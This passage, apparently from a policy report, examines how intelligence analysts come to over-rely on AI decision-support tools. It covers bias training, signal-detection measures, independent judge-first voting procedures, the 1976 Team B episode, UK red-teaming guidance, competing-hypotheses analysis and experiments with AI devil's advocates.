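The games' effects shrank by about a quarter, which is good retention after a single session. The benefits also extended to new contexts and kinds of problem. Bahner's students, by contrast, did not apply what they learned about one function of a machine to another. One possible reason is that the players learned about a general weakness in their own thinking, while the students learned from the missed alarms about one part of a device.

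The six biases did not include automation bias. Anchoring and confirmation bias are close to it, because an analyst may adjust too little from a machine's estimate or look only for evidence that supports it. But the games did not test whether people would reject a wrong recommendation while busy with other work. Skitka's students missed events because they did not look at the gauges, and understanding anchoring better would not have revealed those events.

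Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested whether one of these games improved a decision outside the laboratory. Business students played the game about confirmation bias either before or after they worked on a course case. The researchers did not tell them that the case was part of the study. The students had to decide whether to go ahead with a race, and racing was the inferior choice. Those who had already played the game were less likely to choose to race and offered fewer arguments for it.

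Sellier and colleagues describe four elements of the training, taken from earlier work by Baruch Fischhoff: a warning about the bias, an explanation of which way it pushes people, feedback, and extensive coaching. They attribute the games' large effects mainly to the personal feedback and practice. A short briefing for ministers would usually provide little more than a warning and an explanation. Skitka's lesson on automation bias was similar. The Berlin students received a warning and then at least experienced a failure.

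PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that the trained business students chose the better option more often, and takes this as a reason to think that training did not make them overcorrect. It also cautions that this was a single field experiment. The result is only limited evidence against overcorrection, because the obvious plan in this case was wrong, so students who had simply become more contrary would also have done well. A better test would add a case in which the obvious plan was sound.

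Training on AI systems can also go out of date, because the software may change after the course. An analyst may learn that a program mistakes covered missile launchers for lorries, only for the next version to correct this and make a different mistake. Heng asks how often people would need refresher courses and whether managers would release them from daily work. For practice with specific failures, it may be better to repeat the training after each major software update than at fixed intervals.

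### Distrust is different from discrimination

A trained analyst should reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting many right ones. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Before training, an analyst rejects three of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. She accepts seven wrong answers and rejects nine right ones, for a total of 16 mistakes.

One course makes a trainee more suspicious of every recommendation. She rejects six of the wrong ones but also 27 of the right ones, making 31 mistakes in total. Another course teaches her to recognise signs of error. She again rejects six wrong recommendations, but still only nine right ones, making 13 mistakes. A trainer who tested her only on wrong recommendations would give both courses the same high score.

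Psychologists can separate these two outcomes with a measure from signal detection theory called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. An analyst who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero, however suspicious she is. In the example, d′ is 0.76 before training, when the analyst rejects 30 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. After the course in suspicion it is 0.78 (60 per cent against 30), so she has hardly become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. After the course in recognising errors it is 1.5 (60 per cent against 10).

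General distrust can still be useful when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. The course in suspicion prevents three wrong acceptances but causes 18 extra rejections of correct answers, so it would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of a false assurance that no attack is coming, but probably not of an error in sorting routine photographs.

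In the cockpit and spacecraft simulators, participants could check the aid against a reliable gauge or display, so a suspicious person could test an instruction without rejecting it. Intelligence analysts often have no such reference. If checking gives no clear answer, training analysts to be suspicious may simply make them reject good advice. Berger and colleagues' pooled experiments suggest that this would be harmful, because people already tend to keep their own answer when a correct AI disagrees with them.

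Distrust also does not always stop people from following an aid. Skitka's students underrated theirs and followed it anyway. Lowering an analyst's opinion of the software may not help if she accepts its errors because she has no time to check. Heng cites 2025 experiments in which complacency depended on how workload and other features of the system interacted with people's own characteristics. An office that trains its staff and then doubles the number of reports they must review could easily lose the benefit of the training.

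Training can also make people too confident. Heng warns that analysts with AI-literacy training may overestimate their ability to spot errors or become complacent. An analyst with a certificate might check less because she expects to notice anything suspicious, and her colleagues might check less because they rely on her. A course should ask people how many errors they think they caught and show them the real number. This personal feedback would also show whether their confidence had grown faster than their skill.

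### Why a trained team can still make the same mistake

Skitka found that training reduced acceptance of wrong instructions by about a third. The earlier voting example with nine analysts can illustrate what a similar gain might do for a team. Their shared tool is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and without training each analyst copies it in a random half of cases. Suppose that one course reduces copying to a third of cases whether or not the tool is right, while a better course reduces it to a third only when the tool is wrong.

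| Team | Each analyst wrong | Majority wrong | Majority wrong when the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 30% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Tool, no training | 25% | 17.0% | 82.8% |
| Tool, general scepticism | 26.7% | 13.2% | 58.2% |
| Tool, better discrimination | 22.7% | 12.1% | 58.2% |

General scepticism makes each analyst slightly less accurate, because the tool is more accurate than she is. But it makes the team more accurate, because its members depend less on the same source. A trainer who scored people individually would miss the team's gain and conclude that this course had failed.

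The better course improves both results, but the majority is still wrong more often than it would be without the tool. Training reduces each analyst's chance of adopting the tool's wrong answer to one in three, but all nine analysts still start from that same answer. The earlier tool that was wrong only 5 per cent of the time already helped the team, and this course would help it further.

The errors a course leaves out may matter more to a team than the ones it covers. In Bahner's experiment, practice with one type of failure did not help people with the other. If everyone on a team takes the same narrow course, they all keep the same weakness. Suppose practice reduces an analyst's chance of overlooking one type of error from 80 per cent to 20, but leaves it at 80 for another type. If two analysts take this course, 4 per cent of the errors they practised on will get past both of them, as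 will 64 per cent of the others, or 34 per cent of all errors if the two types are equally common.

If two analysts each train on a different type of error, they will both miss only 16 per cent of errors of either type. This assumes that they miss errors independently and that whoever notices one can convince the other. Training both analysts on both types would reduce the figure to 4 per cent, but an agency with limited time could divide the training within each team. Researchers would need to test this, because analysts who specialise may leave the other type of error entirely to their colleagues.

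The Good Judgment Project showed that shared training does not necessarily make people's errors more alike. A course that teaches analysts better ways to reach their own conclusions may preserve more independence than one that teaches everyone the same list of the system's known faults.

### A trial that would measure agreement

To find out what training does to a team, researchers could randomly assign 180 working analysts to three groups of 60. One group would receive no extra training, one would hear a lecture on automation bias, and one would practise with a system that sometimes gave wrong conclusions and sometimes left out important evidence. The practice group would see which errors they had caught and which they had missed. All three groups would take tests with new cases one week and three months later, to see whether any benefit faded.

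Each test could contain 40 old intelligence problems whose answers the researchers know. Each analyst would see the system's recommendations for a random half and solve the rest without them. The system would be wrong on ten of the 40, so each analyst would see about five wrong recommendations. The researchers could use the unaided answers to measure how well each analyst performs alone and how similar the analysts' errors are without the system's influence.

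The researchers would measure how often people rejected right recommendations and how often they rejected wrong ones, and calculate d′ from the two rates. For each case, they would also count how often two analysts gave the same wrong answer. Agreement alone would be a poor measure of harm, because people should agree more often if training helps them find the right answer.

The count matters because two courses can produce the same average score but very different teams. Suppose analysts accept 40 per cent of wrong recommendations after either course. If, after the first course, each analyst has an independent 40 per cent chance of accepting any wrong recommendation, two analysts will both accept it 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine will accept it 27 per cent of the time. If, after the second course, all the analysts accept the same four out of ten wrong recommendations and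 reject the other six, both figures are 40 per cent.

A trial like this would need more wrong recommendations than most existing experiments have used. Reichenbach and colleagues gave each student only one final test failure, which was enough to compare how many people accepted it but not to find out whether team members would make the same mistakes across many problems. In the proposed trial, about 30 analysts in each group would see the recommendation for a given case, which makes 435 pairs of analysts. Even with that many pairs, one unusually persuasive mistake could distort the result if there were only ten wrong recommendations.

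At an error rate of 5 per cent, an analyst would have to judge 200 cases to see ten wrong recommendations, which would take more than 33 hours at ten minutes a case. Making the system fail more often would shorten the test, but it would also teach people to distrust the system. The researchers could instead prepare a larger set of cases and give each analyst a different selection, with enough overlap to compare their errors. The trial would then cover many mistakes even though each analyst saw only a few.

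After the individual test, groups of five could discuss some of the cases and give a joint answer. Each member would record a private answer before and after the discussion. This would show whether anyone had spotted the error, whether that person had changed her mind, and whether the group had followed the machine's recommendation anyway. An agency could then tell whether its analysts needed more help recognising mistakes or getting colleagues to listen.

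## Does it help to record human judgments before showing the machine's answer?

Even a well-trained analyst will start from the machine's answer if she sees it first. In judge-first procedures, each person forms an independent judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation or a colleague's answer.

### The procedure step by step

Suppose five analysts have to say whether the armoured brigade is about to attack. A judge-first procedure has four steps:

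1. Each analyst studies the evidence alone and writes down her judgment, her confidence in it and her main reasons.
2. Someone outside the team puts the same question to the decision-support system and keeps its answer from the analysts.
3. That person combines all the answers by a rule that the office fixed in advance, such as a vote or an average.
4. The analysts then see the result, the machine's answer and one another's reasons, and start their discussion. They may change their minds, but their first judgments stay on file.

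Under this procedure, the analyst with the blood-supply message would have written it down before learning that four colleagues and the software disagreed with her. The office has to set the rule in advance because a chief who has already seen the answers could choose one that gives the result he expected.

### Adding the tool to a vote of nine

In the earlier voting example, the majority's error rate rose from 9.9 to 17.0 per cent when each of the nine analysts adopted the tool's answer in half of cases. Suppose instead that the analysts vote first and the office then adds the tool's answer to the count.

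The tool is more accurate than any one analyst, so it should have more than one vote. An analyst is right seven times for every three times she is wrong, and the tool is right eight times for every two. When independent judges agree, these odds multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is what counting votes requires:

weight of the tool = ln(0.8/0.2) / ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.386 / 0.847 = 1.64 votes

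This assumes that an attack is as likely as not beforehand, and that everyone misses attacks as often as they raise false alarms.

Nine votes always split by an odd margin. A weight of 1.64 can overturn a margin of one but not three, so the tool changes the result only when the vote is five to four and its answer matches the minority's. Votes of five to four occur in 24.5 per cent of cases. In these cases, four votes on each side cancel out, so the majority is only as reliable as a single analyst, who is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Using the tool's answer instead reduces the error rate to 20 per cent. In another 2.5 per cent of cases, six or more analysts are wrong and the tool can't overturn the majority. The group is therefore wrong 2.5 + 0.2 × 24.5 = 7.4 per cent of the time.

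Recording judgments first helps most when the tool is wrong. In those cases the group is wrong 27 per cent of the time, compared with 82.8 per cent when analysts saw the tool's answer first and adopted it half the time.

| How the team uses the tool | Tool wrong 20% of the time | Tool wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Analysts adopt its answer half the time | 17.0% | 4.7% |
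| Analysts always adopt its answer | 20% | 5% |
| Analysts vote first, then the office adds the tool | 7.4% | 3.1% |

The better tool has a weight of 3.5 votes, so it can also overturn a vote of six to three. An office can use this rule without knowing a tool's exact accuracy, because any weight between one and three votes gives the same results. That range covers every tool that is right between 70 and 93 per cent of the time.

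The calculation also assumes that the analysts' errors are independent of one another and of the tool's. If the analysts share sources, a six-to-three vote is weaker evidence than it looks, and a tool that works from other evidence should get more weight.

### Tests on recorded judgments

Berger's team tested a smaller version of this procedure, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides.

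The result is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person is too. With the accuracies in the voting example, that happens in 56 + 9.8 + 16.8 = 82.6 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for the AI alone and 78.4 per cent for a majority of three people. This method needs an average of only 1.38 people per case, because the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

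In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared this method with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. They used the same ten datasets that showed how rarely people adopt an AI's answer. These covered 1,229 people, including doctors performing colonoscopies and members of the public judging hotel reviews or news headlines. For each case, they took the answers people had given without AI advice, formed every possible pair of people, and worked out what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people who saw the AI's recommendation in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

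Some of the datasets also included an AI that explained its recommendations. The tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51 per cent of the time on that task, which is close to guessing, so their judgments added little useful information.

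Part of these gains may come from adding a second person rather than from independent judgment, because the tree called on a second person in between a fifth and a half of cases, while the advised person always worked alone. The teams were also reconstructions, so nobody in them had to follow the procedure under pressure.

The tree did about 12 percentage points worse than advised people when the AI was wrong and about 10 points better when it was right. Since the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, the gains outweighed the losses. The losses arose because the AI has one of at most three votes, so both people have to be right to overrule it, and they tended to find the same cases hard as the AI did. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time. Advised people who had been right to begin with kept their answer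 80 per cent of the time.

That is a drawback when warning of an attack, where the rare failure may matter most. One remedy is to use more people, as in the vote of nine, where six correct analysts can overrule the tool. Another is to change how readily the machine answers "attack". Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, point out that only one person has to see an attack to produce a warning if the machine always answers "attack", but both do if it always answers "no attack". Settings between these extremes let an office choose how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing a real attack.

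Two of that companion paper's six datasets consist of geopolitical forecasts, which are closer to intelligence analysis. One has 21,302 forecasts by 500 people on 422 questions, and forecasts by a 2024 language model. In all six datasets, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments. But it was always less accurate than the machine alone. Berger and colleagues still argue for keeping people involved, because someone must be accountable for the decision and even advanced systems fail unexpectedly.

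In five of the six datasets, people's judgments were more like each other's than like the machine's. The gap was widest in the other forecasting dataset, where the machine was a statistical model extrapolating from past data. If an office's analysts all think alike, consulting a machine separately may therefore add more variety than adding another analyst would, but the machine reduces variety if everyone reads its answer first.

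### Experiments that make people answer first

In the best-known experiment on making people think before they accept a machine's advice, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The others either had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

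When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient to remove only 8 per cent of the time. People using the three slower designs did so 27 per cent of the time, which was better but still well below the 49 per cent for people with no AI. The slower designs also reduced the share of people who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64 to 48 per cent.

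Accuracy over all the meals was about the same with the slower designs (57 per cent) as without them (56 per cent). The three designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short delay. When the AI was wrong on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the slower designs clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work.

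Participants rated the slower designs as more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. An agency that chooses software by how much its analysts like it could therefore end up with the design that helps them catch the fewest errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted writing, adds that too much interruption can harm performance.

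Professionals may respond differently because they have more reason to trust their own judgment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw an AI's findings together with the X-ray, while the other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings and could then revise it.

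This is one of the few experiments that measured whether seeing the machine's answer first makes people's judgments more alike. Agreement among radiologists, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55 when they saw the AI's findings at once and 0.49 when they judged first. This fits the idea of homogenisation, but the difference is small and the groups were tiny. Higher agreement also does not necessarily mean more shared errors. On the findings where the correct answer was clearest, radiologists who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and slightly less often when it was right (94 against 96). Over all findings, accuracy was 90 per cent for those who judged first and 91 per cent for the others.

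Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so judging first took no longer. But the radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for only 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group, and were much less likely to say it had sped up their work. Fogliato and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with members of the public. Answering first improved predictions only marginally in Green and Chen's experiment, and the order made no detectable difference in one of Fogliato's own.

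### When people will not revise

The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. They changed about 5 per cent of those that had differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate overall (94 per cent). When they had found something that the AI had not flagged, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion (6 per cent of such findings, compared with 11 per cent in the other group). People can become attached to an answer once they have committed themselves to it, so recording judgments first may lead them to anchor on their own answer instead of the machine's.

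This is why the choice of rule in step 3 matters. If the office asks each analyst to reconsider after seeing the tool's answer, most of the tool's information may go unused because analysts may be unwilling to change their minds. If the office counts the tool's answer as a vote, it contributes to the result even when no analyst revises her judgment. The analysts can still discuss the result afterwards, and a five-to-four vote that the tool has overturned is an obvious case to discuss first.

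### When the first judgment is not independent

Even if an analyst records her judgment before seeing the machine's conclusion, the machine has already influenced her if it selected the 40 items she read from a pool of 9,000 or wrote the summary she started from. Adding its answer to the vote then counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the nine analysts have absorbed the tool's answer from its summaries in half of cases, and the office, believing them independent, gives the tool's answer a weight of 1.64 votes. The group is then wrong 19.0 per cent of the time, compared with 17.0 per cent if the office ignored the tool's vote.

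*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) provides some evidence that early help from a language model narrows what people consider. Participants wrote an essay based on a set of documents, with access to the model either from the start or only later. When they had enough time, those with early access made fewer distinct arguments and went back to the documents less often than those who first worked alone. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), citing what appears to be the same experiment, concludes that even help used mainly to find information can influence later deliberation.

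Keeping analysts away from the search tool would solve this, but nobody can read 9,000 items in a morning. An office could instead have three analysts start from the system's forty items while two others use an ordinary keyword search or read a random sample of the items the system ranked low. These two would find less per hour but would be more likely to notice something the system had missed. No experiment has tested this arrangement with intelligence analysts.

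### Crises and questions without a number

When time was short, the essay experiment had the opposite result, with early access to the model helping and access after working alone bringing little benefit. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide cannot hold a secret vote. An office can still prepare in quiet periods by having analysts record their judgments before they see the tool's answer, which would show how often both are wrong on the same cases. It can also decide in advance which warnings may go forward without a second opinion. If a team has a few minutes, one person could judge without the tool while the others use it.

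Some questions also have answers that no rule can combine. If one analyst thinks the enemy commander wants to frighten his neighbour and another thinks he wants to impress his own president, an office can't average the two. It can turn part of such a question into predictions, such as whether the brigade will cross the river by Friday. For the rest, it can collect every written explanation, including the machine's, and discuss the whole list. Voting at that stage would discard the explanations that only one person had thought of.

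### Records that would reveal lost independence

A unit cannot tell whether its judgments are independent by asking its analysts, who may not know how much the software has influenced them. For each case it would need to record:

- each analyst's first judgment, confidence and reasons, with the time;
- any tool she had already used on the case, including its version and what she asked it;
- the sources she opened, and whether she or the software had found them;
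- the machine's answer, and when she saw it;
- her final judgment, the group's answer and, if it ever becomes known, the truth.

Natali and colleagues used a short version of this record in their experiment with logic puzzles. They logged a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer, and noted whether each was right. A sequence of right, wrong, wrong means that the AI's advice may have led someone to abandon a correct answer, while wrong, right, wrong means that the person ignored good advice. An office that keeps only the final assessment can't distinguish between these two cases.

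The same records would show whether analysts tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose two analysts have each been wrong on 12 of 40 cases with known outcomes. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 3.6 cases on average, and rarely on more than six. If they were both wrong on nine, their errors would correlate at about 0.64, and together they would be equivalent to only 1.2 independent judges.

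The unit could test whether the software caused the overlap by comparing pairs who used the same tool with pairs who did not, on the same cases. For current cases, whose outcomes are still unknown, the list of sources is the more useful check. If five analysts agree and, according to the log, all read the same forty items chosen by the same program, their chief can have someone look at the other 8,960 before he signs.

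## Can organised dissent, by people or by AI, break a false consensus?

Recording judgments first preserves the doubts that people already have, but does little for a team that has none. Many writers therefore want governments to assign someone to attack a conclusion, whether it came from a person or a machine. Governments have tried this with human conclusions for decades, and psychologists have tested assigned critics in the laboratory. More recently, researchers have begun to test AI in the same role.

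### Team B and its own mistakes

The most famous attempt to break a false consensus through organised dissent began with a justified complaint about US estimates of Soviet missiles. In 1966, US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1976. It had 1,601, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a CIA history by Raymond Garthoff. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, concluded that the official estimates were too complacent and asked for a competing analysis. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

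According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), three groups of outside experts, together called Team B, received the same data as the official analysts, called Team A. Two groups studied technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Teams A and B wrote separate drafts, then met three times to argue.

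The committee found that the technical groups had a real exchange with the official analysts and contributed constructively, but the group on objectives did not. Its members all came from one part of the spectrum of opinion, which in the committee's view settled the outcome in advance. It spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders. Someone also leaked the dispute to the press.

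Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that a panel meant to find out why the estimates had gone wrong should consist of people who disagreed with them. He added that those it criticised would call any such panel biased. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody can assess an estimate without asking whether it is accurate.

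Nearly fifty years later, we can apply Wallop's test. Garthoff finds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also predicted a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to detect submarines, and treated that absence as ominous. Garthoff was not neutral, because he had taken part in the arms talks that some of Team B's sponsors opposed, but the bomber count does not depend on his politics.

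Team B still has defenders. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an unsigned review in the agency's files, supports "much of" Team B's criticism, but found that its report lacked documentation and was partly too simplistic. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted extracts with an introduction arguing that American assessments still have some of the same faults. Both sides can be partly right. The official estimates had been too low in the 1960s, but Garthoff reports that they overstated the pace of Soviet modernisation every year from 1974 until 1986. By 1976, Team B, appointed to correct the earlier underestimates, was pushing the estimates further towards overstatement.

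Garthoff thinks Team B's direct effect on the estimate was small. Where later estimates moved towards Team B's, he attributes the change to new evidence, such as missile tests in 1977 and 1978. Some accounts credit Team B with making the CIA revise its figures, but the Senate committee rejected a press report that Team B had reversed the estimate.

An agency could repeat this mistake with software. If a program has missed two attacks, the agency may appoint a critic who always argues that an attack is coming. By then a new version of the program may be raising too many alarms.

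### Britain after the Iraq inquiry

Britain's present arrangements grew out of Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war, which reported in 2016. Officials who studied the report concluded that the government had been prone to groupthink. In response, the UK Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook for people who plan military operations. It sets out ten questions, including what the sources of evidence are and whether anyone outside has challenged the assumptions. It gives everyone a duty to invite and offer challenge, and lists warning signs, such as an obvious problem that nobody is questioning.

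One of its questions for officials suits AI output particularly well: does a decision rest on one or two pieces of analysis and, if so, are these robust enough? The three offices that missed the covered missile launchers had all based their reports on one program, but an official could have given that answer only if the reports had named the program.

In *Virtuous Decision-Making in War*, Peter Roberts of the defence think tank RUSI wrote that the handbook "merely scratches the surface" of Britain's poor record in joint political and military decisions. The handbook's advice on how to object is that challenge is not optional, but that officials should choose their moment. A nervous junior analyst could take this as permission to wait until it is too late.

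The third edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) mainly teaches a "red team mindset", in which people routinely apply quick critical techniques to their own work. Earlier editions had focused on separate red teams. The ministry changed the focus because a formal team takes time to assemble, there is often no money for one, and events can move too fast.

Red teaming loses much of its independence when analysts adopt it as a mindset instead of using a separate team. The handbook defines red teaming as the independent application of critical techniques, and still treats a separate team as preferable for complex problems. An analyst who questions her own assumptions may notice a weak inference, but she has read only the same forty items. The mindset is therefore better suited to catching errors of reasoning than errors in the software's selection of items.

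In 2022 the ministry also set up the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge. The office runs red-team exercises and wargames, commissions work from outsiders, and has worked with the Foreign Office to develop training in challenge. Defence Intelligence supplies it with material that can rebut the office's own reports. Chilcot's findings explain why Britain wanted more dissent, but they are not evidence that these arrangements produce it. There appears to be no public evaluation of whether decisions improved after either handbook was published or the new office was set up.

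### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Laboratory studies give some support to assigning a critic. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three ways for groups of business students to settle a case. Some groups worked towards consensus. In others, part of the group acted as devil's advocate and attacked the proposal. A third set used dialectical inquiry, in which one side built a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debated.

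Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decision more readily and were keener to keep working together, so how members felt about a method was a poor guide to the quality of its recommendations.

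In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to hold the view they were assigned to argue. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three. A companion paper from the same year reported that people who faced an assigned advocate tended to think of further support for their original view.

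The two results are compatible, because an assigned critic can help a group and still help less than a sincere dissenter. Schweiger's team compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth's team compared an assigned critic with a sincere dissenter. Neither study used AI or working intelligence analysts. Nemeth's team measured the ideas that dissent prompted, which matter only if they lead to a more accurate judgment.

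One reason for the difference may be that a sincere objection is itself evidence. Suppose ten of a unit's 100 assessments are wrong. If a devil's advocate must oppose all 100, the chief learns nothing from the fact that he objects, and she has to judge every argument on its merits. A colleague who speaks only when she has a doubt might object to six of the ten wrong assessments and nine of the 90 right ones. An assessment she objects to would then have a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 per cent for the unit's assessments overall.

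Sincere dissent requires someone who has a doubt. The analyst with the blood-supply message has one, and a chief who asks for her view will learn more from it than from a colleague assigned to disagree. Nobody in the three offices that missed the launchers had a doubt, so only an assigned critic could have objected.

### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also try to build dissent into their analysis through structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for making reasoning explicit. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then marks in a table whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. She then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, instead of collecting support for a favourite.

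An analyst might explain the brigade's activity as an exercise, preparation for an attack or a bluff. Parked fuel lorries are consistent with all three, so they do not help her choose between them. The request for blood supplies fits an attack much better than an exercise. If she began 80 per cent confident in an exercise, with an attack as the only alternative, and such a request is ten times as likely before an attack, her confidence in an exercise should fall to about 29 per cent. ACH draws her attention to the request, but a table that only marks it "inconsistent" does not show how far she should revise her estimate.

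Tests with analysts have been disappointing. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH on a problem with a known statistical answer. Those who had learned the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it could make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

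Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reached a similar result in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). Analysts trained in ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. The researchers cut the average error by 61 per cent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts. This supports collecting separate judgments and combining them by rule.

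These results weaken the case for an AI "Chief Skeptic", which two staff members of the US Army's Command and General Staff College propose in Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026). The system would apply ACH and demand numerical probabilities instead of vague assurances. They claim it would have dismantled the argument that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction by making policy-makers consider that Saddam Hussein might be bluffing.

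A machine would at least complete every step, which Dhami's analysts did not. But the claim about Iraq relies on hindsight, and ACH can only assess the evidence in its table. If each report from Curveball had been given its own row, the table would have held many rows of evidence against the hypothesis that Iraq was bluffing, all from one man. The sceptic would first have had to trace the reports to their source.

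### AI as the critic

The Turing Institute's 2022 study suggested that an ideal system for analysts might be "a bit feisty or argumentative". Language models now make such a system cheap to build, and an AI critic has no career to risk by disagreeing.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), by Chiang, Lu and colleagues, reports the most relevant experiment. The same researchers had earlier compared individuals and groups using an AI to assess offenders. Groups again received recommendations from an AI, but this time a language model raised objections. In some groups it argued against the AI's recommendation, and in others against the majority view. Some versions of the language model could reply to the group, while others only stated their case.

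The researchers reported cautiously that objections to the AI's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The critic usually added little to participants' perceived workload, and they thought more highly of the versions that could reply. The result suggests that the critic should challenge the AI's conclusion, especially when the majority view merely reflects it.

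Other researchers have used AI to protect people who disagree. For *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Soohwan Lee and colleagues put 48 people into groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. When a language model offered counterarguments, members were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, and the junior members benefited most. The study examined how people experienced the discussion, so it cannot show whether the decisions became more accurate. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a related system that rephrases a junior member's view and presents it to the group, so that nobody else knows who holds it.

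That could help the analyst with the blood-supply message, who might tell a machine what she would not tell her chief. But if she is the only person who opened the message, her colleagues will guess that she raised the objection. Nemeth's findings suggest that colleagues may also dismiss the objection as something the software produces at every meeting, even though it came from a person with evidence.

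An AI can also interfere with a discussion that was going well. For a master's thesis from Taiwan, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) formed teams of three people and one AI agent, who communicated through a messaging app. Each person held some facts that the others lacked, and the team had to pool them to find the best answer. Some agents asked members for facts they had not yet shared, some drew together what people had said, some did both, and some did not intervene.

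The teams whose agent did not intervene were the most accurate. Agents that only asked questions brought out more unshared facts but increased mental effort, and decision quality fell. Agents that only summarised were pleasant to work with but did not get people to share more. Combining questions with summaries offset some of the harm. Hsu acknowledges that some members' initial preference for the right answer may have influenced the results. None of the agents was a devil's advocate, so the thesis is not evidence against AI criticism as such, but it does show that getting a hidden fact into the conversation may not be enough to improve the decision. For example, five analysts could hear about the blood supplies, fail to connect the request with anything else, and still report an exercise.

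The American intelligence research programme REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) would bring in the critic earlier. Its sponsor, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency, wants a generative AI system that comments on an analyst's draft report, pointing out evidence she may have missed and the strengths and weaknesses of her reasoning. She can consider the comments alone, so they don't disrupt a meeting. No published trial yet appears to show whether such comments make analysts' conclusions more accurate. A useful trial would also check whether analysts who receive comments from the same system start to make the same mistakes, because a shared critic, like a shared adviser, can make reports more alike.

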